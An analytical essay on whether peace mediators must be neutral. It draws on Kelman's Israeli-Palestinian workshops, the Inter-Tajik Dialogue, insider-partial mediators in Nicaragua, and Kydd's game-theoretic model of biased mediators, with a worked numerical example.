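Kelman was modest about what the workshops achieved. He thought they had helped prepare the way for the Oslo accord of 1993, in which Israel's government first accepted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as a negotiating partner. He also thought that some ideas in the official negotiations had come up earlier in his meetings. But he told Tibon that he could not point to any dramatic impact on the conflict, and that the real importance of his work was in "creating and preserving a sense of possibility".

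### Americans and Russians in Tajikistan

Kelman's team mirrored the two sides of the conflict, while the team behind the Inter-Tajik Dialogue was balanced between two outside powers, the United States and Russia. Tajikistan fell into civil war soon after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and about one in seven of its people fled their homes. Three Americans, including Saunders, and three Russians set up the dialogue in 1993. They had worked together since 1981 in a task force of the Dartmouth Conference, a dialogue between American and Soviet citizens that began in 1960.

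The organisers first spoke with more than a hundred Tajikistanis to learn whether they would talk to their enemies and could listen to other views. Conciliation Resources' *Inter-Tajik Dialogue* describes how the organisers sought broad representation of the factions and mostly chose people from the second or third level of authority, who could explore ideas more freely than leaders. One American and one Russian facilitated the first meeting, in March 1993. Participants spent most of the first three meetings venting their feelings about the war, until someone said they needed to work out how to start negotiations on bringing the refugees home.

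That raised the problem of who would speak for a scattered and divided opposition. Participants discussed it at the fourth meeting, in the autumn, and within two months opposition leaders had met in Tehran and agreed on a common platform, which two members of the dialogue signed. At the fifth meeting, in January 1994, the pro-government participants questioned their opponents about the platform for two days and left saying they thought there was a basis for negotiation. The government agreed to UN-mediated talks about a month later, and the parties signed a peace agreement in 1997. A senior Tajikistani official said that after six meetings of the dialogue nobody could credibly argue that negotiation was impossible. Conciliation Resources adds that the government was also under sustained diplomatic pressure and knew that the war's toll was rising.

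Russia had troops in Tajikistan and supported the government, so the opposition would have been suspicious of a purely Russian team. Having both Russians and Americans on the team presumably made it harder to see the dialogue as Moscow's or Washington's project, and neither group had to hide its nationality. The organisers were also open in their first grant proposals about wanting to see whether people from within the civil war could design a peace process for their country, and they left the agenda to the participants.

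Saunders thinks a moderator should share the experience of the dialogue and "not be neutrally detached", but he also expects moderators not to take sides. He objects to definitions of this work that require an impartial third party. Senior participants from each side jointly chaired the Dartmouth Conference and two dialogues between Americans and Chinese. Saunders takes these examples to show that facilitation is a set of tasks, such as setting the agenda and enforcing the ground rules, which people from the two sides can share. Princeton University (2001) reported that the Tajik group later set up a second dialogue without third-party moderators.

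But Saunders did not believe that being open about a tie always made it acceptable. When he discussed a similar dialogue for Afghanistan in 2001, he insisted that any American moderator be wholly separate from the US government, because people in the region mistrusted it so much. An American official would therefore have been unacceptable even if he was open about his loyalties.

### What 35 community mediations suggest

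These cases rely heavily on the memories of organisers and their admirers. Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard tested part of the argument more directly, though in much smaller disputes. They surveyed the parties and mediators from 35 real sessions at community mediation centres, asking whether the mediator treated the parties equally (symmetry) and explained what he or she had done or was about to do (transparency), how neutral the mediator was, and how satisfied people were with the process.

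The parties overwhelmingly rated their mediators as neutral, and the mediators rated themselves even higher. Parties who saw more symmetry or transparency also tended to see more neutrality, and symmetry seemed to matter more. Symmetry and neutrality were both associated with greater satisfaction, but transparency was not. Speaking order and speaking time did not correlate significantly with how equally the parties felt treated. If that holds elsewhere, the physicist chairing the missile talks should not expect equal speaking time alone to reassure anyone.

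The study weakly supports the idea that people judge neutrality largely by conduct. The sample was small, and nearly everyone thought the mediator neutral, so there were few suspicious parties to learn from. The results are also correlations between opinions held by the same people, and someone who liked the outcome may have remembered the mediator as fair, transparent and neutral because of it. Transparency in the study meant explaining one's behaviour. A mediator who says "I will now see each of you alone for ten minutes" is transparent in this sense without revealing any opinions, so the study does not show whether Mulcahy's advice to disclose biases would work.

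### How convictions get into the talks

Critics can accept that the Quakers and Kelman were honest and fair-minded and still object that convictions affect a third party's choices. They may influence whom it invites, what it puts on the agenda and which words it uses in the summary, and the third party may not notice.

Kelman himself reported a summary that went wrong. At a workshop in the early 1980s, the Palestinians said that any solution would require acceptance of the PLO as their people's legitimate representative. When the third party summed up each side's needs, it wrote instead that Palestinians needed to choose their own leaders and have others accept those leaders as legitimate. The Palestinians pointed out that the summary left out the PLO. Kelman explains that his team had been trying to state the need underneath the demand, as his method required. There is no sign that anyone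 meant to help the Israelis, but the team had removed the words that Israel's government, which refused to deal with the PLO at the time, would have found hardest to accept.

The choice of participants may matter more. John Marks is the president of Search for Common Ground, a Washington organisation that runs such dialogues. In his contribution to Saunders's chapter, he writes that most meetings between Arabs and Israelis had included only dovish Israelis, who reflected a limited perspective. His organisation invited right-wing Israelis to Rome in 1991, including a hard-line reserve general. The organisers of the earlier meetings probably excluded the right unintentionally, because people who believe in dialogue tend to know others who do, and those are the people who accept invitations. Outsiders can seldom check these choices because, as Rouhana complains, practitioners publish little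 about their methods, including how they select participants and third parties.

Defenders of a committed third party have three remedies. The third party can disclose its convictions, work with co-facilitators who have different loyalties, and let the parties object to anything it does. The last remedy worked well in Kelman's example. By correcting the summary, the Palestinians showed the Israelis how central the PLO was to them. The next day, the Israelis corrected the Palestinians, who had said they could easily reach agreement with non-Zionists like the ones in the room. The Israelis replied that they were loyal Zionists. Each side learned that it had been talking to people from the other's mainstream. Kelman writes that they could therefore conclude that negotiations between the two mainstreams were possible as well as necessary.

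Disclosure is less helpful than it seems. A delegation may learn that the facilitator favours a ban on missile tests, for example, but it cannot tell from this alone whether that is why verification is first on the agenda, and the facilitator may not know either.

Co-facilitators can catch each other's mistakes if their opinions differ, but organisers usually balance a team by nationality or ethnicity instead. Kelman's Jewish and Arab colleagues had all chosen to work at bringing the two sides together. An Israeli who wanted to annex the West Bank, or a Palestinian who wanted no Israeli state at all, would probably have found nobody on the team who agreed. The Americans and Russians in Tajikistan likewise shared a belief in negotiation. After the peace agreement they continued with work that, according to Sustained Dialogue's *Tajikistan 1993-2005*, aimed to strengthen the foundations of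 democracy. These convictions are attractive, but a second facilitator who shares them will not notice when they shape the agenda.

The right to object protects only people who are present and can see what has happened. The Palestinians could compare the summary with what they had just said. Someone who was never invited cannot object to the invitation list, and the participants may not notice his absence. A delegation, especially the weaker one, may also hold back an objection because it needs the third party's goodwill. During the Nigerian war, the Quakers sponsored two initiatives by other people: an attempt at a truce by Roger Fisher, from Burton's first panel, and a plan by Charles Diggs, an American congressman, for a new airstrip for relief supplies to Biafra. Both failed. Some Nigerian officials doubted that these outsiders were neutral and held it against the Quakers. The officials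 had plenty of chances to tell the Quakers so during the war, but Sampson records them making the criticism only in private, after the war had ended.

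## The case for mediators who belong to the conflict

A pastor or village elder who mediates in a war in his own country has to live there after the talks end, unlike Burton's academics, the Quakers and Kelman, who could go home. Some researchers think this gives the parties more reason to trust him. In *Mediating Conflict in Central America* (1991), the sociologists Wehr and Lederach developed this idea from Nicaragua's conflicts of the 1980s.

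### Confianza and the insider-partial

Wehr and Lederach use *confianza* (Spanish for "trust") to mean the trust that comes from lasting personal ties. They argue that in Central America this kind of trust produces the insider-partial, a mediator whose connection with the parties existed before the mediation and will continue after it. They associate the outsider-neutral with post-industrial societies.

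The word "partial" in "insider-partial" refers to the mediator's relationships, not to favouring one side in running the talks. Lederach, in *Conflict Management in Other Countries*, later described partiality as a resource that came from belonging to the network and being trusted. An insider-partial has a large stake in whether the fighting stops, and almost certainly has opinions too.

Insiders appeal as mediators partly because they have to live with whatever the parties agree. A local pastor will still be in the village when a hasty truce fails, whereas a foreign envoy can count the truce as a success and take another posting.

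Insiders also know more about the parties than outsiders do. Each side in a war hides what it would settle for and how long it can keep fighting, so enemies may miss a deal that both would have accepted. *Peace from the Inside* (Svensson and Lindgren, 2013) suggests that insider-partials can reduce this problem. For example, a mediator who has known a commander for twenty years may be able to tell whether a stated limit is real or a bluff.

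Finally, people can hold an insider to account. *The Inside Story* (Dziatkowiec, 2017) quotes Svensson and Lindgren's argument that insiders have "a reputational incentive to stay honest" because they will keep living beside the parties. But this incentive should reassure both sides only if the mediator cares about his reputation with both. A priest whose parishioners all support the rebels has little to lose among the government's supporters. The government may be able to influence him only by force, which could make him obey without giving him a reason to be honest.

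### The Moravian Church and the war on the Atlantic Coast

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, overthrew Nicaragua's Somoza dictatorship in 1979. They came from the Pacific side of the country, which is mainly Catholic and Spanish in heritage. The Miskito and other indigenous peoples of the Atlantic Coast saw them as "Spaniards", their traditional enemies, according to *Miskito-Sandinista Conflict in Nicaragua in the 1980s*. Missionaries from the Moravian Church, a Protestant denomination, had arrived on the coast in 1849 and learned the Miskito language. By the 1980s the church was an important institution in most Miskito communities.

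The indigenous peoples wanted to run their own affairs, while the Sandinistas wanted to make them part of a new revolutionary nation. Fighting broke out in 1981. Mehuron (1991) reports in *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* that the government removed whole villages along the Honduran border and relocated nearly 20,000 people, saying this was for their protection. Another 30,000 fled to Honduras. The indigenous fighters had loose links with the Contras, the US-backed rebels who wanted to overthrow the government, but their aim was self-rule.

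The first peace talks, between the government and MISURASATA, an indigenous organisation led by Brooklyn Rivera, began in late 1984. They were held in Bogotá and Mexico City, and several foreign governments observed. Rivera broke them off in May 1985 because the government would not recognise what he called the Indians' historical rights. In August 1987, the five Central American presidents signed Esquipulas II, a regional peace plan devised by President Oscar Arias of Costa Rica. Under its protection, the indigenous leaders asked the Moravian Church, and in particular its head, Andy Shogreen, to act as a channel to the Sandinistas.

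The Miskito had reason to trust the Moravian Church, since many of them belonged to it and its leaders knew what they had been through. *Miskitu Moravians in Mesoamerica* (Snyder, 2020) reports that Fernando Colomer, an earlier head of the church, had filmed interviews with Miskito pastors about abuses under the Sandinistas.

The government's trust is harder to explain. Mehuron, whose article relies heavily on Lederach's account, writes that the Moravians had built good relationships with the Sandinistas in the early 1980s. Relations between the Miskito and the government were collapsing in those years, so the Moravians' ties to the Sandinistas must have survived considerable strain. The government may also have had few alternatives, since it needed someone the indigenous leaders would listen to.

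### The commission and its terms

Rivera's new organisation, YATAMA, and the government formalised the church's role on 26 January 1988 in an *Agreement on the Functions of the Conciliation Commission*. Shogreen led the Moravian members, supported by six colleagues. The other organisation on the commission was CEPAD, a government-registered Protestant relief charity whose president was the Baptist pastor Gustavo Parajón. CEPAD probably helped to reassure the government. Lederach, an American Mennonite, was the technical assistant and the only foreigner. He had been writing his doctoral thesis in Costa Rica, where some of the Moravian pastors attended his workshops on conciliation.

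The commission had six functions:

- to facilitate communication between the two parties;
- to chair and moderate the talks under normal parliamentary rules, clarifying possible misunderstandings and listing points of mutual interest;
- to oversee the progress of the talks;
- to oversee and bear witness to compliance with any agreements;
- to make recommendations;
- to arrange the time and place of meetings.

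These terms did not require the members to be neutral, or even use the word "impartial". The parties relied on rules of procedure and on their knowledge of the people they had named. They also let the commission recommend solutions, which Burton would not have allowed. The duty to monitor compliance suited people who would still be in the country after the signing.

One member, the Moravian pastor Norman Bent, had already shown his sympathies. Two days earlier, he had welcomed Rivera back from exile at a church service in Managua and called his homecoming "a cause for great celebration", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Indian Rebels Open Talks, Reject Sandinista Demand*. An outsider-neutral mediator who greeted one delegation this way might not have lasted until the first session.

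### The talks of 1988

The talks opened at the Moravian Church in Managua, and the interior minister, Tomás Borge, took a hard line. He had wanted Rivera's group to come straight from the airport to his ministry, and when Rivera refused, security agents kept the group waiting for three hours. Borge then told four American advisers to the delegation to leave the country. He also demanded that the delegation publicly oppose US aid to the Contras before it could visit the coast. He eventually gave way on the visit and let two of the advisers stay. It is unclear how much the commission contributed to these compromises.

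Each session began with prayers and a reading from Scripture. On 2 February, Borge and Rivera signed the *Basic Preliminary Accords between the Government of Nicaragua and the Organization YATAMA*. The government recognised the coastal peoples' right to autonomy within the Nicaraguan state and their communal rights to land, forests and waters. The parties postponed one of the hardest questions, where the traditional lands began and ended.

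They also agreed to "avoid offensive military actions" while they negotiated, and to start discussing a "formal cease fire" by 1 March. Lederach told Mehuron that not calling the truce a ceasefire "permitted both sides to move on to other concerns". The commission may only have helped the parties return to a phrase that both already knew, although the wording looks like skilful mediation. After Rivera broke off the earlier talks, he said that his organisation would keep to an agreement to avoid "offensive military action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985).

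Mehuron writes that the talks broke down three times before the parties agreed on a "procedural" ceasefire later in 1988. The indigenous side's own account, YATAMA (1989), is gloomier. In the second round, in March, YATAMA's delegation presented a draft peace treaty, but the parties reached no further accords. The third round ended in deadlock, and the government cancelled the fourth in June. Eight months later, the talks had not resumed. Most of YATAMA's fighters were observing a truce in place, still armed. Refugees had stopped returning in large numbers, and many who had come back had fled to Honduras again.

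The war ended with the land question unsettled. In 1989 the Sandinistas announced elections for the following year, and the exiled leaders decided to return and take part. The Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Indian Leaders Will Return for Nicaragua Vote* that their spokesman said the war against the Sandinistas had failed. The Sandinistas lost the election, and the new president put Rivera in charge of a commission on the coast's affairs.

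Mehuron's statement that the mediation team "brought an end to the armed conflict" is too strong. The talks of 1985 and 1988 each produced a promise to avoid offensive action but stalled over land and autonomy. The 1988 talks also produced a signed statement of principles, and the truce mostly held, but much else had changed by then. The Sandinistas had admitted that their policy towards the Indians was mistaken, the regional peace plan was in force, and YATAMA described its people as exhausted and impoverished.

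The case is better evidence that insiders can keep a party's trust when talks fail. In February 1989, with the talks frozen, YATAMA reaffirmed the commission's mandate and blamed the government alone for the deadlock. The government's opinion of the commission by then is less clear. It had cancelled the talks, but not necessarily because it was unhappy with the mediators.

### Cardinal Obando and the Contras

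Cardinal Miguel Obando y Bravo, the archbishop of Managua, was a more surprising mediator in Nicaragua's other war, because he was the Sandinistas' leading critic. He spoke out against Marxist teaching in schools and compulsory military service, and refused to condemn US aid to the Contras, who put him on their posters. The foreign minister, himself a priest, called him "the principal accomplice of aggression against our people". Obando replied that the minister was a devil sent to divide Catholics. The government seized the church's printing press, silenced its radio station and expelled Obando's spokesman.

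Yet in November 1987 the government asked him to mediate with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Obando Was Critic of Sandinistas* gives several reasons. About 85 per cent of Nicaraguans were Catholic, and a Western ambassador said that Obando would lend credibility to a peace process that gave the Sandinistas legitimacy. He had also mediated twice in the 1970s, when Sandinista guerrillas took hostages and exchanged them for prisoners, one of whom was Daniel Ortega, who was president by 1987. Obando's strict rule in those negotiations was that neither side could change a demand after making it. In 1974 the guerrillas realised too late that they had left a comrade off their list. Obando refused to add the name, and the man spent two more years in jail.

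The Contras accepted Obando at once. One of their directors said they were willing to accept any recommendation he offered, because he wanted the same democracy and freedom that they did. A European ambassador was less sure that Obando would always take their side, since his first interest was the survival of his church. Obando had remarked privately that he and Ortega might hold their jobs long after the foreign leaders had gone, and so had good reason to settle the conflict. This is the insider's stake that Wehr and Lederach value, although *confianza* seems the wrong word for his relationship with the government. The Sandinistas accepted him, apparently because they knew him well and needed his authority.

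Obando's place in the conflict was not enough to secure an agreement. A round of talks in the Dominican Republic broke down in December 1987 over who would attend. The government had named two foreigners as its negotiators, and the Contras would not meet them unless a Nicaraguan official was also present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicaraguan Truce Talks Break Down*. The following February, in Guatemala, Obando offered his own proposal, which he described as a bridge between the two sides. When they could not agree on it, he suspended the talks and complained that neither team had enough authority to make decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicaragua Cease-Fire Talks Suspended; Future in Limbo*.

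He and Ortega then blamed each other in public statements and letters. Obando said the Sandinistas had caused most of the difficulties but offered to go on mediating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). He may have been right about who was at fault, but it is hard to mediate for a president while arguing with him in public, and the UN's later guidance advises mediators to keep public criticism of the parties to a minimum. The two sides signed a truce at Sapoá, in southern Nicaragua, on 23 March 1988. Obando and the Secretary-General of the Organization of American States attended as the two witnesses.

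Obando's case shows that a government may accept a known opponent as a mediator when it needs his endorsement, but not that it will keep trusting him when the talks go badly. Obando had shown some independence from the Contras' political allies by signing a statement that recognised the government's steps to comply with the peace plan, even though opposition leaders had urged him not to. But when he blamed the government for a failure, it could easily reply by pointing to his history as an opponent.

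### How seven insiders try to keep both sides' trust

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private organisation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts, uses local mediators alongside foreign ones. Dziatkowiec's collection contains interviews with seven of the local mediators, from Mali, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand, Myanmar, Tunisia and Indonesia.

Much of their advice is about small matters of conduct. David Lambo, a Nigerian who had been a senior UN refugee official, warned that people notice whom a mediator sits with at lunch. After a heated session he would sit with neither side. Alice Nderitu, from Kenya, avoids clothes that people might associate with one party and tries to show no emotion. When a representative asks to see her, she brings other mediators along as witnesses, because people can easily misreport a private conversation. Shienny Angelita, from Indonesia, divides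 her time equally and gives every side the same messages, including the unwelcome ones.

Other methods depend on the mediator being useful to the parties. Nilar Oo, who works in Myanmar, finds ways to get papers written when the parties need to see their options on an issue. Abdelkader Sidibé held workshops for the Malian government's negotiators and separate ones for the armed groups. These workshops helped HD win a mandate to support the talks.

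The seven disagree about whether mediators should reveal their opinions. Theerada Suphaphong, from Thailand, sets out a range of options without openly favouring any. When one side asks why she will not condemn the other, she answers that her job is to prevent violence, not to assign blame. Lambo thought a mediator could say that one approach was more likely to end the violence. Omeyya Seddik, a Tunisian former activist against the dictatorship, goes furthest. He considers mediators who claim to be neutral dishonest, and says, "If you don't define your position, no one will trust you." In Tunisia he and his colleagues sometimes defended one option over another, explained why, and stressed that the parties had to decide. He later built trust with the security forces, his opponents when he was an activist.

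Nderitu admits that "deep down, you know who has the better case". She writes down the question of what would be best for the people in her notebook and keeps returning to it. This may keep her from helping a delegation she likes, but a mediator's idea of what is best for the people is also a view on the substance of the dispute.

Seddik resembles the insider-partial more closely than most of his colleagues do. HD looks for people with strong connections to the country but typically none to its main political or military actors. It helps Sidibé that his grandfather was a regional chief in Mali, but also that his community, the Peul, has not been a key actor in the conflict. Nilar Oo has never belonged to a political movement. Their experience is better evidence for the value of local knowledge than for the value of partiality. The interviews, which HD published to celebrate its own staff,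 also include no testimony from the parties about how fair these mediators seemed.

### Who counts as an insider

Whether someone is an insider depends on the conflict and on who is judging. Villagers may regard a mediator from the next valley as a stranger, while diplomats in Geneva call the same person local. Dziatkowiec notes that the Kenyan general Lazaro Sumbeiywo was an outsider when he mediated between Sudan's government and the southern rebels, but an insider when he supported Kofi Annan's mediation in Kenya in 2008. Dziatkowiec also lists Arias among the famous insiders, citing Wehr and Lederach. As president of Costa Rica, Arias was an insider to Central America's crisis but a foreigner in Nicaragua's war. People can also become insiders through their work, as scientists from rival states may after years of collaboration.

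A vague boundary between insiders and outsiders need not matter much in practice, since the parties can decide for themselves whom they trust, but it matters more for the theory. Lambo wondered whether empathy and impartiality, more than ethnic identity, make someone an insider. He recalled a Ghanaian UN official whom people in Haiti loved because he spoke Spanish and cared about them. But if "insider" means someone whom both sides trust, the claim that insiders win trust is true by definition and cannot help anyone choose a mediator. To be useful, the theory has to define insiders by things people can check before the talks, such as where the mediator lives, whom they have worked with, or whether they will stay.

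The evidence for the theory is also thin. Lederach co-wrote the study that introduced the insider-partial, served on the commission it describes, and was the main source for Mehuron's article. He knew the events unusually well, but he was not a detached judge of their success. Svensson and Lindgren, writing 22 years later, call their work the first effort to study insider-partials systematically. It covers unarmed uprisings between 1970 and 2006, so it provides little direct evidence about mediation between a government and an armed movement like YATAMA.

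### Pressure, danger and mixed teams

An insider may be too vulnerable to retaliation to speak frankly. The expulsion of Obando's colleagues showed that a government can punish a churchman by punishing others in his church. Guerrillas can threaten mediators directly. In East Timor, the rebel leader Alfredo Reinado threatened to kill Angelita and her colleagues because he thought they were siding with the government, while senior officials accused them of being close to the rebels. They responded by travelling without guards to show that they trusted both sides. Angelita, an Indonesian, could at least leave East Timor, but a mediator working at home would have had to keep living near whoever made the threat.

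Closeness can also damage trust. Seddik notes that people may see a mediator who shares their culture as easy to manipulate. Lambo said that in a country as diverse as Nigeria, an insider may be considered partial by others "before even opening his mouth".

Outsiders are better placed for some of the work. Nderitu thinks an outsider could ask South Sudan's leaders whether their war was about ethnicity or personalities, whereas the same question from an insider would sound like criticism. The researcher Simon Mason, whom Dziatkowiec quotes, says outsiders have a home to return to and a government that will look for them if they are kidnapped. They can therefore deliver the worst news, such as a lack of international support for an agreement, and leave on the next plane. Armed groups also often prefer outsiders because, according to Angelita, they see foreigners as having more international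 legitimacy, which lends the talks credibility.

Wehr and Lederach concluded that the insider's continuity and knowledge complement the outsider's objectivity and distance, and recommended that mediation teams include both, particularly in the developing world. Such a team combines people with different degrees of closeness to the conflict, unlike the balanced teams in some civil wars, whose members lean towards different sides. The Nicaraguan case already had this mixture, since Lederach was a foreigner and, under the February accords, the commission was to invite eight other countries, from Cuba to Norway, to act as witnesses. The case therefore cannot show what the pastors would have achieved without outside help.

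The parties may also want different mixtures of local and foreign involvement. In Papua, an Indonesian province with a movement for independence, the opposition welcomed HD's international profile because it wanted a foreign presence. The government was uneasy about having one, so HD worked as a "silent partner" behind a national research institute. In Tunisia, HD sometimes withdrew or handed an activity over to a local partner because some participants would not discuss sensitive matters in front of a Western organisation.

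## The case that a mediator who favours one side is more believable

A government that mediates is often allied with one of the parties, and the other party often accepts it anyway. In 1975 Saadia Touval, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, argued that mediators do not need to be impartial to be accepted or to succeed. Most scholars had assumed that they did. In *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, Zartman (2008) thinks this assumption came from bargaining between unions and employers. Touval had a recent counter-example in the Middle East, where President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had relied on the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, although the United States was arming Israel.

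Touval argued mainly that a mediator can press its friends to concede. Kydd later added that a party has more reason to trust a warning from a mediator who shares its preferences.

### Mediators with influence over their friends

Because mediating takes money, prestige and leaders' time, Zartman and Touval (1985) infer in *International Mediation* that a government which takes on someone else's quarrel usually wants something for itself. It may want to end a conflict that is dividing its allies or letting a rival into the region, or it may care little about the conflict and hope for the gratitude of one or both parties. The parties accept mediation because they want a better result than they could get by fighting on or talking directly, and they judge a mediator by whether it can help them get one.

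After its war with India over Kashmir, Pakistan let the Soviet Union mediate at Tashkent in 1966, even though the Soviets had supported India. The Soviets had a reason to treat Pakistan well because they were worried about its growing friendship with China. They were also close enough to India to bring it to an agreement. Both armies withdrew to their pre-war lines, though neither country strengthened its claim to Kashmir. The United States similarly accepted Algeria as a mediator in 1980, when Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage, because Algerian diplomats could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini.

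In Rhodesia, African nationalists suspected Britain and the United States of sympathising with the white minority government. According to Zartman and Touval, this made them more promising as mediators, since they might be able to "deliver" the government's consent. The Americans openly wanted majority rule, the nationalists' central demand, but the white government still accepted their mediation because it saw no way to win the war.

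A mediator's closeness to one side helps the other only if the mediator is willing and able to use it. In Zartman's account of Cyprus, Turkey considered the European Union and, to a lesser extent, the United Nations biased towards Greece and the Greek Cypriots, and expected them to secure Greek Cypriot agreement to a settlement that Turkey could accept. But the EU had already promised Cyprus membership without making it conditional on a settlement, so it had little left to offer. The Greek Cypriots refused the terms, and Turkey gained nothing from the mediators' bias.

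Zartman and Touval also see a limit to partiality. The parties must still believe that the mediator wants a result both can accept, and a mediator who simply promotes one side's interests will lose the other side. Powerful mediators do not always have much influence. Promises of aid and threats to withdraw support can help, but in the cases Zartman and Touval studied, influence came mainly from the parties' own need for a way out.

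These cases show that biased mediators can succeed, but not that bias makes success more likely, because Zartman and Touval drew mainly on successful mediations and did not compare them with similar attempts by unbiased mediators. The argument also covers only mediators with something to offer or withhold. Zartman and Touval describe a mediator who only carries messages and suggests ideas as having no preference among the possible settlements, but Kydd argues that even this weak mediator may need to be biased.

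### Kydd's model

At some point most mediators tell one side that it must concede something or the other side will fight. The warning is useful if true, but the side hearing it has to ask whether the mediator would say the same thing even if it were false.

Kydd puts this into a game between two players who are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. Player 1 prefers the present division to a fight. Player 2 may or may not prefer to fight. Argentina was in player 1's position after it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Britain was in player 2's. The game has four steps:

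1. Chance sets player 2's cost of fighting at some value between 0 and *k*, all equally likely. Only player 2 learns it.
2. The mediator receives a signal about whether this cost is low enough for player 2 to prefer fighting to the present division. The signal is sometimes wrong.
3. The mediator reports the signal to player 1, truthfully or not.
4. Player 1 offers player 2 a share, *y*, and keeps the rest. Player 2 accepts or fights.

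If player 2 accepts, player 1 gets 1 − *y*. If they fight, player 1 wins with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is *p* minus its cost of fighting, and player 2's is 1 − *p* minus its own cost.

The mediator's payoff depends on a bias term, *b*. A deal gives the mediator *b* times player 1's share. A fight gives the mediator *b* times *p*, minus the mediator's own cost of conflict. A mediator with *b* = 0 does not care who gets what and only wants to avoid a fight. If *b* = 1 and the mediator's cost of conflict equals player 1's, the mediator has the same preferences as player 1. If *b* is negative, the mediator favours player 2.

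In this game, a speaker loses nothing by talking, and nobody punishes a lie. Economists call such communication "cheap talk". It can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when a stranger tells you the time. Kydd therefore looks for the values of *b* at which the mediator would report both kinds of signal truthfully, assuming player 1 believes the report.

### A worked example

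Kydd illustrates the model with *p* = 0.4, a current division that gives player 1 a share of 0.6, *k* = 0.4, signals that are wrong 40 per cent of the time, and conflict costs of 0.3 for both player 1 and the mediator. The results below come from putting these values into the equations.

Player 2 now has 0.4 and could expect 0.6 from a fight, before costs. It therefore prefers fighting to the present division if its cost is below 0.2, which is true half the time. An offer of 0.6 would satisfy player 2 whatever its cost, and an offer of 0.4 would concede nothing. If player 1 offers an amount *y* between these, player 2 fights if its cost is less than 0.6 − *y*. The probability of a fight is *a*(0.6 − *y*), where *a* depends on what player 1 believes. It is 2.5 if player 1 has heard nothing useful, 2 if player 1 believes a report that player 2 is unlikely to fight, and 3 if player 1 believes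 a report that player 2 is likely to fight.

A bigger offer makes a fight less likely but leaves player 1 with less. The best balance is an offer of *y* = 0.75 − 1/(2*a*). With no information, player 1 offers 0.55, and the risk of a fight is 12.5 per cent. Player 1 offers 0.50 if it hears that player 2 is unlikely to fight, and about 0.58 if it hears that player 2 is likely to fight.

The mediator knows how player 1 will react, and can compare the truth with a lie:

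| Signal the mediator receives | What the mediator reports | Player 1's offer | Risk of a fight | Mediator's payoff if *b* = 0 | Mediator's payoff if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to fight | Unlikely (true) | 0.50 | 20% | −0.060 | 0.420 |
| Unlikely to fight | Likely (lie) | 0.58 | 3.3% | −0.010 | 0.406 |
| Likely to fight | Likely (true) | 0.58 | 5% | −0.015 | 0.401 |
| Likely to fight | Unlikely (lie) | 0.50 | 30% | −0.090 | 0.380 |

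A mediator who wants only peace does better by saying "they will fight" whatever the signal. When player 2 is unlikely to fight, telling the truth encourages player 1 to offer less, which raises the risk that player 2 will fight. Lying cuts that risk from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. But player 1 can work out that the mediator would give the same warning in every case. The warning then contains no information, and player 1 goes back to offering 0.55, as if there were no mediator.

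A mediator who shares player 1's preferences does better by telling the truth in both cases. The mediator does not want player 1 to concede more than necessary, so player 1 can believe the mediator who says a concession is necessary.

The mediator does better by telling the truth after either signal if its bias, *b*, is between about 0.78 and 1.38. After a signal that player 2 is unlikely to fight, the mediator's payoff is 0.4800*b* − 0.060 from telling the truth and 0.4161*b* − 0.010 from lying, so the truth is better if *b* is above about 0.78. After the opposite signal, the payoffs are 0.4158*b* − 0.015 and 0.4700*b* − 0.090, so the truth is better if *b* is below about 1.38. A mediator with a stronger bias, whom Kydd calls "more royalist than the king", would hide the danger to stop player 1 from conceding.

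In this example, a mediator with only a mild sympathy for player 1, such as *b* = 0.5, would therefore still lie to keep the peace. But both limits rise and fall in proportion to the mediator's cost of conflict. If that cost were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a bias of about 0.26 would be enough to make the mediator honest. The mediator's honesty depends on how much they care about player 1's share compared with how much they dread a fight. A mediator who cared about neither would have no reason to lie, but few mediators are indifferent to war.

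The example also shows that believable warnings do not necessarily make peace more likely. Compared with having no mediator, an honest one cuts the risk of a fight from 15 to 5 per cent when the signal is that player 2 is likely to fight. When the signal is that player 2 is unlikely to fight, the honest mediator raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, because player 1 offers less. The two signals are equally common, so the average risk stays at 12.5 per cent. The two effects also cancel out whenever player 1's best offers lie between a full concession and none. In this example mediation mainly helps player 1 to avoid unnecessary concessions, although Kydd writes that mediation in the model reduces the likelihood of conflict. Player 1's average offer falls from 0.55 to 0.54, and its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.406 to 0.410.

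Kydd's argument is a problem for third parties whose only known wish is to stop a war. The Quakers warned General Gowon of a long guerrilla war, but he could expect pacifists to say this whether or not they thought it likely. He may also have dismissed it simply because he judged the rebels' strength better than they did.

### Haig in Buenos Aires and Chernomyrdin in Belgrade

Kydd opens with two mediators who gave much the same warning. After Argentina invaded the Falklands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy, Dick Walters, to tell the Argentine leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that without a negotiated settlement Britain would fight and the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did.

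Haig believed that an honest broker must be neutral, and he tried to act impartially, but he admitted that his sympathy was with the British. He wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he would have had a reason to say that Britain would fight even if he had doubted it. In the model's terms, he was a mediator biased towards player 2 who was trying to warn player 1. Galtieri could still have discounted what Haig said even if Haig had treated both sides equally.

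In June 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, a Russian envoy, went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. NATO had been bombing Serbia to stop its forces from driving the Albanian population out of Kosovo. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd thinks Milosevic believed the warning because Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia and would have told him if it had thought NATO was bluffing.

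The comparison fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. By June 1999 NATO had been bombing Milosevic's country for weeks, so he already knew it was willing to use force, whereas Galtieri had not yet fought the British. Kydd acknowledges in a footnote that Andrew Stigler, another political scientist, disputes his reading of Kosovo. Stigler argues that Russia's preferences were no longer aligned with Milosevic's and that the threat of an invasion was not important. The first claim would mean that Chernomyrdin succeeded without the bias Kydd's theory requires, and the second would mean that the warning did not cause the success.

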